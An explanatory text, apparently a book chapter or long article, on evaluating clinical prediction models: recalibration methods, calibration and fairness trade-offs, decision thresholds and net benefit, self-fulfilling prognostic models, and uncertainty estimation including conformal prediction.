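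Some researchers still treat high p-values as confirmation of good calibration. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure*, from January 2026, does this with p-values of 0.68 and 0.52. It also reports an intercept of exactly 0.000 and a slope of exactly 1.000 in a separate group of validation patients. Logistic regression always produces those values on the data used to fit it but almost never on new data, so the team may have refitted the model to those patients before testing it.

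### Three ways to recalibrate

A model that ranks patients well but gives wrong probabilities often doesn't need to be rebuilt. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and passes its output through a correction curve, which researchers fit to labelled cases that the model was not trained on. The three best-known methods differ in the shapes this curve can take. In the formulas below, *z* is the model's output in log-odds and σ is the function that converts log-odds to a probability.

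*Platt scaling* outputs σ(*az* + *b*). It fits two numbers, *a* for the spread and *b* for a general shift. Clinical statisticians call nearly the same procedure logistic recalibration, and Van Calster's team used it on ADNEX.

*Temperature scaling* outputs σ(*z*/*T*) and fits only the temperature *T*. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that the statistician David Cox used the same one-number formula in 1958 to test calibration. Temperature scaling could not have repaired ADNEX, because no single temperature moves some probabilities towards 50% and others away from it. A predicted risk of 10% needed to rise to about 20%, and one of 70% needed to rise to about 84%.

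*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. The algorithm sorts the calibration patients by score and treats each one as a group with an event rate of 0 or 1. It merges neighboring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher event rate, and stops when the rates never fall as the score rises. The resulting step function can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores.

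In the example with 300 patients, all three methods give corrected probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%. Platt scaling gives *a* = 0.63 and *b* = 0, temperature scaling gives a temperature of about 1.6, and isotonic regression fits three steps.

These methods can't move a patient above someone who originally scored higher, because they use only the score and don't give a higher score a lower probability. The exception is Platt scaling with a negative *a*, which reverses the order, but *a* is negative only when the model ranks worse than chance. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may shift AUROC slightly. To improve the ranking, researchers have to refit the model or give it better inputs. The team in Innsbruck re-estimated the weights of all the predictors, which takes a fairly large sample.

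More flexible curves also need more data. A step in isotonic regression estimated from 20 patients with a true risk of 20% has a standard error of nine percentage points. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression overfits more easily than Platt scaling. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared smooth curves on 104 datasets with two outcomes. Adding a shift to temperature scaling gave a noticeable improvement, but adding a third parameter, which lets the curve bend, helped only with larger calibration sets.

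Temperature scaling can go wrong even though it fits only one number. If a model classifies every calibration case correctly, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and all later predictions become 0% or 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing the procedure from making a model more confident than it was before scaling.

### How well recalibration works

Guo and colleagues, who popularized temperature scaling, found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. One network that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, raised the ECE to 25.5% because the team had to fit about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 images. With more than two categories, temperature scaling also has the advantage of keeping the top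 answer for each image the same.

Newer models do not always need recalibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug measured its effect by log-loss, a strictly proper measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, but reduced it by about 10% on average because some models improved a lot. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but slightly worsened log-loss on average. Log-loss probably worsened because isotonic regression can assign an event a probability of exactly 0%, which makes log-loss infinite if the event occurs. Beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling with a more flexible curve, helped most often, in 67% of cases. Several of the strongest models rarely benefited from recalibration.

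These results provide little evidence about models moved to another hospital, because the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases and there was no shift in prevalence to correct. Recalibration was also at a disadvantage, because part of the models' training data was set aside to provide the calibration cases.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, including chest and breast images. They judged each method by its effect on proper measures, because ECE is sensitive to design choices and does not register damage to the ranking. Methods that fit a smooth curve did better than those that sort predictions into bins. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, therefore seems a sensible start for a hospital with a few hundred labelled patients and a model whose predictions are generally too high or too low,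 followed by a check on separate patients that it has helped.

Recalibration cannot always correct problems introduced in training. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) describes a model that ranked children very well, but its highest predicted risks were still too extreme after isotonic regression. The study attributes this to class weighting, a training technique that makes rare outcomes count for more. Class weighting may have caused the error, but isotonic regression should remove most of it given enough data, so the calibration set may have been too small.

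A correction also goes out of date as patients and treatments change. For this reason, the developers of the main American risk models for heart surgery re-estimate them periodically, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review from August 2026.

### Calibration within patient groups

A model can be well calibrated overall but overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another. Suppose a model gives each of 200 women a 20% risk of cancer, and 40 of them have it, so the predicted and observed rates match. But if 100 of the women are past menopause and 30 of the cancers are among them, the model should have predicted 30% for those women and 10% for the others. Plotting calibration for each group reveals these errors, and with enough patients in each group, researchers can recalibrate the groups separately.

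Patients belong to many groups at once, by age, sex, ancestry and hospital. *Multicalibration* means calibration across many overlapping groups, and researchers have designed algorithms for it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites recent tests in which Platt and temperature scaling were competitive with these algorithms.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) stresses that good calibration in every group does not make a model fair. For example, a model could use the full ultrasound at one hospital but give every woman at another the average risk there. It would be calibrated at both hospitals, but at the second it could not distinguish women at high risk from those at low risk.

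Many people would therefore also ask for equal error rates, so that a healthy woman is equally likely to get a false alarm whichever group she belongs to. In general, no model can have both equal calibration and equal error rates. The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than White ones to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was equally well calibrated for both groups.

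Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that such a conflict is almost unavoidable. Take a group in which a share π has the disease. Let *y* be the average predicted risk of those who have it and *x* the average predicted risk of those who don't. If the model is calibrated in this group, the average prediction equals the prevalence:

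(1 − π)*x* + π*y* = π

which can be rearranged to

*x* = (1 − *y*) × π / (1 − π)

Equal treatment in the sense of Kleinberg and colleagues means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. But if π differs between the groups, so does π / (1 − π), and the equation can hold for both only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. The model would have to give 100% to everyone with the disease and 0% to everyone else. A model can therefore meet all the conditions only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal in the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting them only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal.

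A similar result holds for yes-or-no classifications. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from a formula that follows directly from the definitions:

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged by the model who have the disease, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 75% in each of two groups of 1,000 women, with a prevalence of 20% in one group and 50% in the other.

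| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 180 of 200 | 450 of 500 |
| Healthy women flagged | 60 of 800 | 150 of 500 |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 30% |

A flagged woman is equally likely to have cancer in either group, and the model detects the same share of cancers in both, but a healthy woman in the second group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and the false positive rates were 45% and 23%, respectively.

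Chouldechova's first version wrongly stated that equal calibration guarantees equal PPV. PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, so a group with more people far above it can have a higher PPV. The fuller version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), states the result for scores that have equal PPV at a given threshold.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one kind of fairness over another. For a treatment decision, the case for calibration within groups is stronger, because the doctor and patient have to act on the risk before anyone knows the outcome. The false positive rate is also a poor guide to how well a group is served, since *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that making predictions worse for a group can lower its false positive rate. Without better inputs, a hospital could equalise the rates in the example only by setting different thresholds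 for the two groups, and two women with the same risk of cancer could then get different operations.

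## From a probability to a decision

A calibrated risk is an estimate of how likely cancer is, but a surgeon's choice of operation also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Decision theory combines this probability and these harms through a decision threshold. The net benefit measure uses that threshold to test whether a model leads to better decisions than treating everyone alike.

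### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose a woman's tumour has a probability *p* of being malignant. Compared with the smaller operation, advanced surgery does her an amount of good *B* if the tumour is malignant and an amount of harm *H* if it is benign. On average, the surgery is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

At the decision threshold *t* the two sides are equal, which gives

*t* / (1 − *t*) = *H* / *B*

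If *B* is nine times *H*, the odds at the threshold are 1 to 9 and *t* is 10%. Using ADNEX's usual threshold of 10% therefore means accepting nine needless operations per cancer. A threshold of 5% means accepting 19, and one of 40% means accepting three for every two cancers. Using RMI's usual cut-off means accepting only about one per cancer, which amounts to treating a missed cancer as hardly worse than a needless operation.

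The risk threshold for treating a patient falls as the treatment becomes more effective. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. Suppose the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug prevents one heart attack in ten. Only patients with a risk above 10% gain from it, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, which equals the rate of the side effect. If the drug prevents one heart attack in five, the threshold falls to 5%.

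Researchers often take the cut-off from their data instead, choosing the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important and implies that the best cut-off is the prevalence. In the ADNEX group that would be 49%, the proportion of women who had cancer.

The formula for *t* also assumes that the probabilities are right. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for the 894 women, so the best cut-off was below the 10% given by the formula. A cut-off of 6% did the least total harm when Van Calster and colleagues counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless operation.

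### Net benefit

Net benefit gives a model credit for its true positives (TP) and deducts its false positives (FP), weighted by the odds of the threshold. For *N* patients,

net benefit = TP / *N* − (FP / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a 10% threshold, each false positive has a weight of 1/9, so ADNEX's 164 false positives offset about 18 of its 414 true positives. Dividing the remaining 396 by 894 gives a net benefit of 0.443. The same calculation works for strategies that need no model.

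| Strategy at a 10% threshold | Cancers given advanced surgery | Benign tumours given advanced surgery | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Operate on everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Operate on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow ADNEX with its risks divided by 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.443 is as good as finding 44 cancers per 100 women and causing no needless operations. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, here 0.485.

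ADNEX does only slightly better than operating on everyone. It spared 296 women a needless operation, which at this threshold counts as much as finding about 33 cancers, but it missed 20 cancers. The net gain is therefore equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among 894 women. Operating on everyone is hard to beat when half of the women have cancer. If only 5% had it, and ADNEX kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its net benefit would be about 0.010, while operating on everyone would have a net benefit of −0.056, worse than operating on no one.

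The last row of the table shows the effect of poor calibration. With its risks divided by 100, ADNEX ranks the women as well as before, but using it is much worse than operating on everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a real example, a model for deciding on prostate biopsies. It underestimated the risk of cancer, so using it had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

### How to read a decision curve

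Doctors and patients disagree about the harms, so one threshold is rarely enough. A *decision curve*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit at a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues explain it with an imaginary study of men who have a high blood level of prostate-specific antigen. Doctors routinely offer all such men a biopsy, but only 10% of those in the study have a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, could select men for biopsy. The formula gives these values:

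| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy only men with a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.018 |

On the plot, each strategy is a line, and the highest line at a given threshold is the best choice. The test is better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 7%. The imaginary study also includes a statistical model with an AUROC of 0.79, whose line is the highest at every threshold above 2–3%. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

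Researchers should agree on the range of thresholds with clinicians before they look at the curve. Vickers and colleagues set the upper limit at 20%, because they think nobody could reasonably insist on a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Within that range, a man with school-age children might want a biopsy even if his risk is low, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might want one only if his risk is higher. If a model has the highest line throughout the range, it is worth using regardless of the patient's preferences. If the lines cross, its benefit is unproven or limited to people with certain preferences. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies at all thresholds from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had agreed on.

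Some researchers mistakenly use the decision curve to choose the threshold. They find that a model does best at thresholds of 30–40% and then advise treating patients above that risk, although the threshold should come from the harms of the two errors. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* also warns against plotting a very wide range of thresholds, since much of the curve then covers values that nobody would use for the decision.

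Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line for the net benefit the model would have if it were perfectly calibrated. The gap between this line and the model's actual net benefit shows how much recalibration could help. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, the recalibration described earlier raised net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444.

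### Objections to net benefit

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that net benefit assesses a model at one threshold at a time, while the right threshold is often in dispute. For example, authorities disagree on whether to recommend tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, once a patient's risk reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Net benefit averaged over that range is hard to interpret, because it counts every true positive as 1 even though treatment may be worth less to one patient than to another who values survival equally but minds the side effects less.

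Flores and colleagues propose an alternative based on the Brier score, which equals the average harm from wrong decisions if every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers criticised the Brier score in 2017 because that average includes thresholds no clinician would consider, so Flores and colleagues average only over the plausible range. They tried this on four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had tuned to a 2% threshold. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but its average harm over thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was about 18% lower than that of the other models.

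This objection matters only when decision curves cross. Millard and colleagues prove that, at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest loss, where the loss is the one that the Brier score averages across thresholds. If one model is best at every plausible threshold, there is no need to average.

Decision curves usually lack confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues defend this with the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If one route has taken 30 minutes on average and the other 35, the person should take the faster one, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is right for a choice that cannot wait, but a hospital can often postpone adopting a model and collect more data. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help to decide whether more research is needed. The counts in the table give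 a rough 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.025 for ADNEX's lead of 0.014 over operating on everyone, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

Net benefit also doesn't include the burden of using the model unless researchers subtract it. To estimate that burden, they ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through the model's measurements to find one case if the model were perfect. If the answer is 100, for instance because the model needs an invasive test, they subtract 1/100 from its net benefit. A deduction of that size would remove most of ADNEX's lead.

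Using a fixed threshold also assumes that there is room to treat everyone above it. If 30 patients are above the threshold but an intensive care unit has only ten free beds, the staff need to know which ten to admit. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures for such cases, such as the share of true cases among the ten highest-scoring patients, or AUROC if the number of beds varies. Calibration matters less here if all the admitted patients would benefit.

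### Accurate predictions that do harm

An ovarian tumour is already malignant or benign when the woman has her scan, and the choice of surgery cannot change that. Prognostic models, by contrast, predict outcomes that treatment affects, so doctors who act on such a model change the outcomes that researchers use to test it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can therefore make care worse and still discriminate well.

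In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy under the new policy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who gain nothing.

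Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group but has no effect in the second.

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

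A model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse. Withholding treatment from these patients leads to twenty more deaths within six months, which makes the prediction more accurate and raises the model's AUROC.

The general proof uses the same setting. Patients fall into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and they now treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. This changes the treatment of exactly one group. AUROC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move further apart, which can happen because the group with the worse outlook got worse or because the other group got better. A rise in AUROC alone therefore does not show whether patients benefited.

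| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes a common use of prediction, such as giving a new preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, those people have fewer heart attacks, and their outcomes become more like those of people at low risk. The model's AUROC then falls, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

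This harm can occur however well the model discriminated in the historical data, so good external validation does not protect against it. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose, even when treatment effects were moderate and the treatment helped patients on average. In some cases AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Their result about calibration follows from one equation. For each group of patients,

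change in outcome = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where the change in treatment is −1 for a group that loses it, 0 for a group whose care stays the same and +1 for a group that gains it. For the fast-growing tumours this is −1 × 20 points, a drop in survival of 20 percentage points. A model that was calibrated before the hospital used it predicted the old survival rate in each group. It can be calibrated afterwards only if the new rates equal the old ones, so the left side must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as before, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions.

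That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If a model led doctors to stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, the model's survival predictions would stay calibrated and those patients would avoid the side effects. The theorem also doesn't apply to diagnostic models such as ADNEX, which can remain calibrated while improving the choice of surgery. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave for future work the more realistic cases in which patients vary continuously or doctors already treated some patients but not others.

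Still, the result creates a problem for routine recalibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model now predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. The hospital can at least see from this gap that something has changed. If it refits the model to the new data, the model will predict 20% and be perfectly calibrated, with a higher AUROC than before, and the harmful policy will look better supported.

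Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients expected to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen, and nobody will notice if the machine has improved enough to save them. Direct evidence of harm is scarcer, though *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites research in which self-fulfilling decisions about resuscitation affected survival.

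*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would slow the feedback but would not replace the missing observations. Once a hospital no longer treats any patient with a fast-growing tumour, its new records contain no evidence of how treatment would have affected these patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want researchers to evaluate what happens to patients when doctors use a model. The best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Where that isn't feasible, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend smaller clinical studies. Hospitals can also monitor treatment decisions and outcomes in groups chosen in advance, but if they compare results from before and after the model was introduced,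 they can mistake the effects of other changes in care for effects of the model.

They also recommend building a model that predicts a patient's outcome under each treatment, or the difference between those outcomes. For the radiotherapy patients, it would estimate a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, which supports the opposite policy. Such models need large randomised trials with detailed patient data, or observational records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

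## How a model produces confidence for a single case

Calibration and net benefit measure how well a model performs across many patients. The confidence a doctor sees for one patient comes from the model itself or from a procedure developers add to it, and each method can help detect only some errors.

### The model's own probability

A neural network that assigns images to diagnoses first computes a raw score *z* for each diagnosis. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

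probability of diagnosis *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

This probability takes no extra computation to produce. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which more elaborate methods did not consistently beat it.

Its main weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 across the diagnoses in the training data, whatever the input. Vanderbilt Health illustrates this with a network trained to tell African mammals apart. Given a picture of a jaguar, which lives in South America, it may confidently answer "leopard", because "unknown" is not one of its options. Smaller changes in the input can also lead to confident errors. Buettner's *Leveraging Calibrated Uncertainty Estimates for Biomedical Applications* shows two melanomas from different cities. A network correctly labelled the one from Barcelona as melanoma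 but labelled the one from Sydney as a harmless mole, both with 99% confidence.

Recalibration corrects these probabilities only for cases like those in the calibration data, and it can make them worse for other cases. Buettner reports that, in a test of more than 1,000 image models, large-scale pretraining and heavy alteration of the training images tended to make networks underconfident. Temperature scaling can correct this underconfidence, but the same correction can leave a network overconfident at a new hospital, where it makes more mistakes.

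### Disagreement between models

To build an *ensemble*, developers train several networks for the same task, usually from different random starting points. They run each new case through all of them and report the average probability and the spread. Suppose five networks estimate the risk of cancer for two patients:

| | Five estimates | Average | Uncertainty within the networks | Disagreement between them |
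|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| Patient B | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 50% | 0.105 | 0.145 |

The last two columns split up the variance of the outcome. If network *m* gives probability *p*ₘ and the average is *p̄*, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ) + variance of *p*ₘ

The first term on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. For patient A, all the networks give the outcome a probability of about 50%, and only a different kind of measurement is likely to help. For patient B, the training data were not enough to determine the answer, but data from more patients like B might be.

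*Uncertainty-aware ensemble of foundation models differentiates glioblastoma from its mimics* applies this idea to brain tumours. Its system, PICTURE, distinguished glioblastoma from a lymphoma that can look similar under the microscope, with an AUROC of 0.924 to 0.996 in five independent groups of patients. It also identified samples of 67 rare cancer types that were neither.

Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training and prediction. They also miss errors that all their members share. For example, five networks trained without images of jaguars can all label a jaguar "leopard". The spread of an ensemble's predictions reflects only what the developers varied between its members. In the ovarian tumour experiment described earlier, models that differed only in their random sample of 10,000 patients gave nearly the same predictions, but the predictions varied more when the models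 also differed in design and hospital.

*Dropout sampling*, or Monte Carlo dropout, gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on and run the same case through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different network. *ToxLens* (2026), a model that predicts whether molecules are toxic, uses 30 runs, for example. The spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developers choose, and does not guarantee any particular error rate. *ToxLens* therefore reports the spread only as extra information and uses a different method, conformal prediction, to decide which answers to output.

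*Bayesian neural networks* put a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of fixing each weight at one value. Training starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the data, and the prediction is an average over all plausible weights. Exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so developers approximate it, for example by using a distribution for only the last layer's weights or by dropout sampling. The quality of the resulting probabilities depends on the prior and the approximation, which are both hard to check.

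*Evidential networks* estimate confidence with one network and one run. For a choice between two diagnoses, the network outputs two amounts of evidence, *a* and *b*, which define a Beta distribution over the probability of the first diagnosis. The average of this distribution, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the predicted probability. Evidence of 2 and 2 gives a probability of 50% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, while evidence of 200 and 200 gives the same probability with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Training labels show which diagnosis was right but not how much evidence the network should have had, so the amounts depend heavily on how developers set up the training. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines the network's output with information from similar known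 molecules.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how much a new case resembles the training cases. Developers represent each case as a list of numbers, such as the chemical features of a molecule or the values in one of a network's inner layers. They calculate the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A large distance is a warning that the case may be out of scope.

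*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that these methods measure unfamiliarity rather than error, so developers usually have to recalibrate the distances before using them to estimate errors. A borderline tumour can look like many training cases and still be hard to classify. Distances inside a network can also mislead, because training can place very different inputs close together, and an unfamiliar input may then seem familiar.

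Direct comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) tested uncertainty methods, including ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations, on 22 datasets about how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs, and whether the drugs are toxic. An ensemble of networks with dropout sampling had the best average rank, but the results did not show that it was better than other ensembles. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, came first on many datasets but did poorly on others. The neural networks used the same settings for every uncertainty method, and these were chosen to give the best predictions rather than the best uncertainty estimates, so methods that need their own tuning may have been at a disadvantage.

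The study recommends testing any new molecular model against both LightGBM and an ensemble of networks, using several ways of splitting the molecules into training and test sets. For a developer who can train and run several networks, an ensemble seems a sensible default. But none of these methods guarantees how often its answers will be right.

### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of diagnoses instead of just one, with a guarantee that the set contains the true diagnosis at a chosen rate. The most widely used form, *split* conformal prediction, works with any trained model and needs only some labelled cases that the model was not trained on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps.

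Suppose a clinic has a network that classifies skin lesions, and 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses for calibration. The clinic accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. For each of the 99 patients, the clinic calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the network did badly.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say this 90th smallest score is 0.85.
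3. For a new patient, it calculates the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were true, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than 0.85.

| Diagnosis | Network's probability | Score if true | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mole | 0.58 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Benign keratosis | 0.11 | 0.89 | No |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |

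The patient's set is "common mole or melanoma". A patient whose mole had a probability of 0.97 would get the set "common mole" alone.

The guarantee requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 and could just as well have been one of them. If all 100 scores are ranked, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability of 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

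Conformal prediction does not require a good network. Even if the probabilities were random noise, the sets would contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because they would include most of the diagnoses. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't replace the methods above. For a numerical prediction, developers can divide the error on each calibration case by the ensemble's spread for that case and set the cut-off from these ratios. If the cut-off is 2, the output is the prediction plus or minus twice the spread, so the interval is wider for patients on whom the networks disagree more.

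The 90% is also an average over all the calibration groups the clinic might have drawn. With one particular group of 99 patients, the long-run rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 patients it will usually be between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also covers *full* conformal prediction, which avoids setting patients aside but takes far more computation.

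Prediction sets are less useful when there are only two possible answers, because a set with both rules out neither. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a guarantee of including the right answer for 90% of patients allows very different results. A model could give the right answer alone for 80% of patients, the wrong answer alone for 10%, and both for 10%. It could also give both answers for 90% and the wrong answer alone for 10%.

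### Patients whom the guarantee leaves out

An overall rate of 90% can be an average of 95% for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest. In the extreme case, the sets could be right for everyone in a group that makes up 90% of patients and wrong for everyone else. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

Mehrtens and colleagues found this problem in a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions. The sets met their overall target for containing the true answer, but they contained it too often for common moles and too rarely for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want.

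The standard fix is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group of patients or for each diagnosis. For melanoma, the clinic calculates the cut-off from calibration patients who had melanoma, and includes melanoma in a new patient's set if melanoma's score is below that cut-off. This makes the rate 90% for every diagnosis, but each diagnosis needs at least nine calibration patients for a 10% error rate, or 19 for a 5% error rate. With fewer patients, the position in step 2 is higher than the number of scores.

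Zhong, Wang and colleagues examined this trade-off in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), using models that forecast brain and memory measurements of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Before looking at the results, they picked the subgroup they expected to be at highest risk for each of eight attributes, including age and genetic risk. For a ninth attribute, sex, they had no such expectation and used men. The table shows how often the forecast bands contained all of a patient's true values in one of the two cohorts, when the target was 95%.

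| Subgroup | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-off | Combined repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Two copies of the risk gene *APOE4* | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| Severe impairment (CDR-SB score above 4) | 88% | 73% | 95% |

A cut-off calculated from all patients was too low for the severely impaired, whose forecast errors were more extreme, and adding more patients would not have changed that. Separate cut-offs failed because the subgroups were small. When a subgroup has too few calibration patients, Zhong and colleagues use its highest score as the cut-off. With *n* calibration patients, this cut-off covers a new patient with a probability of only *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 83% for five patients.

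Across both cohorts, two models and two target rates, at least one of the standard methods fell short of the target in 57 of 68 combinations. The abstract attributes all 57 shortfalls to the shared cut-off, but the paper's table contradicts this. The combined repair collects calibration scores from several rounds of training to give each subgroup more of them, and it keeps a small subgroup's cut-off at or above the shared one. It made the bands 1.6 times as wide for the two clinical subgroups in the table. The rates are rough because they come from only 40 to 45 follow-up visits per subgroup.

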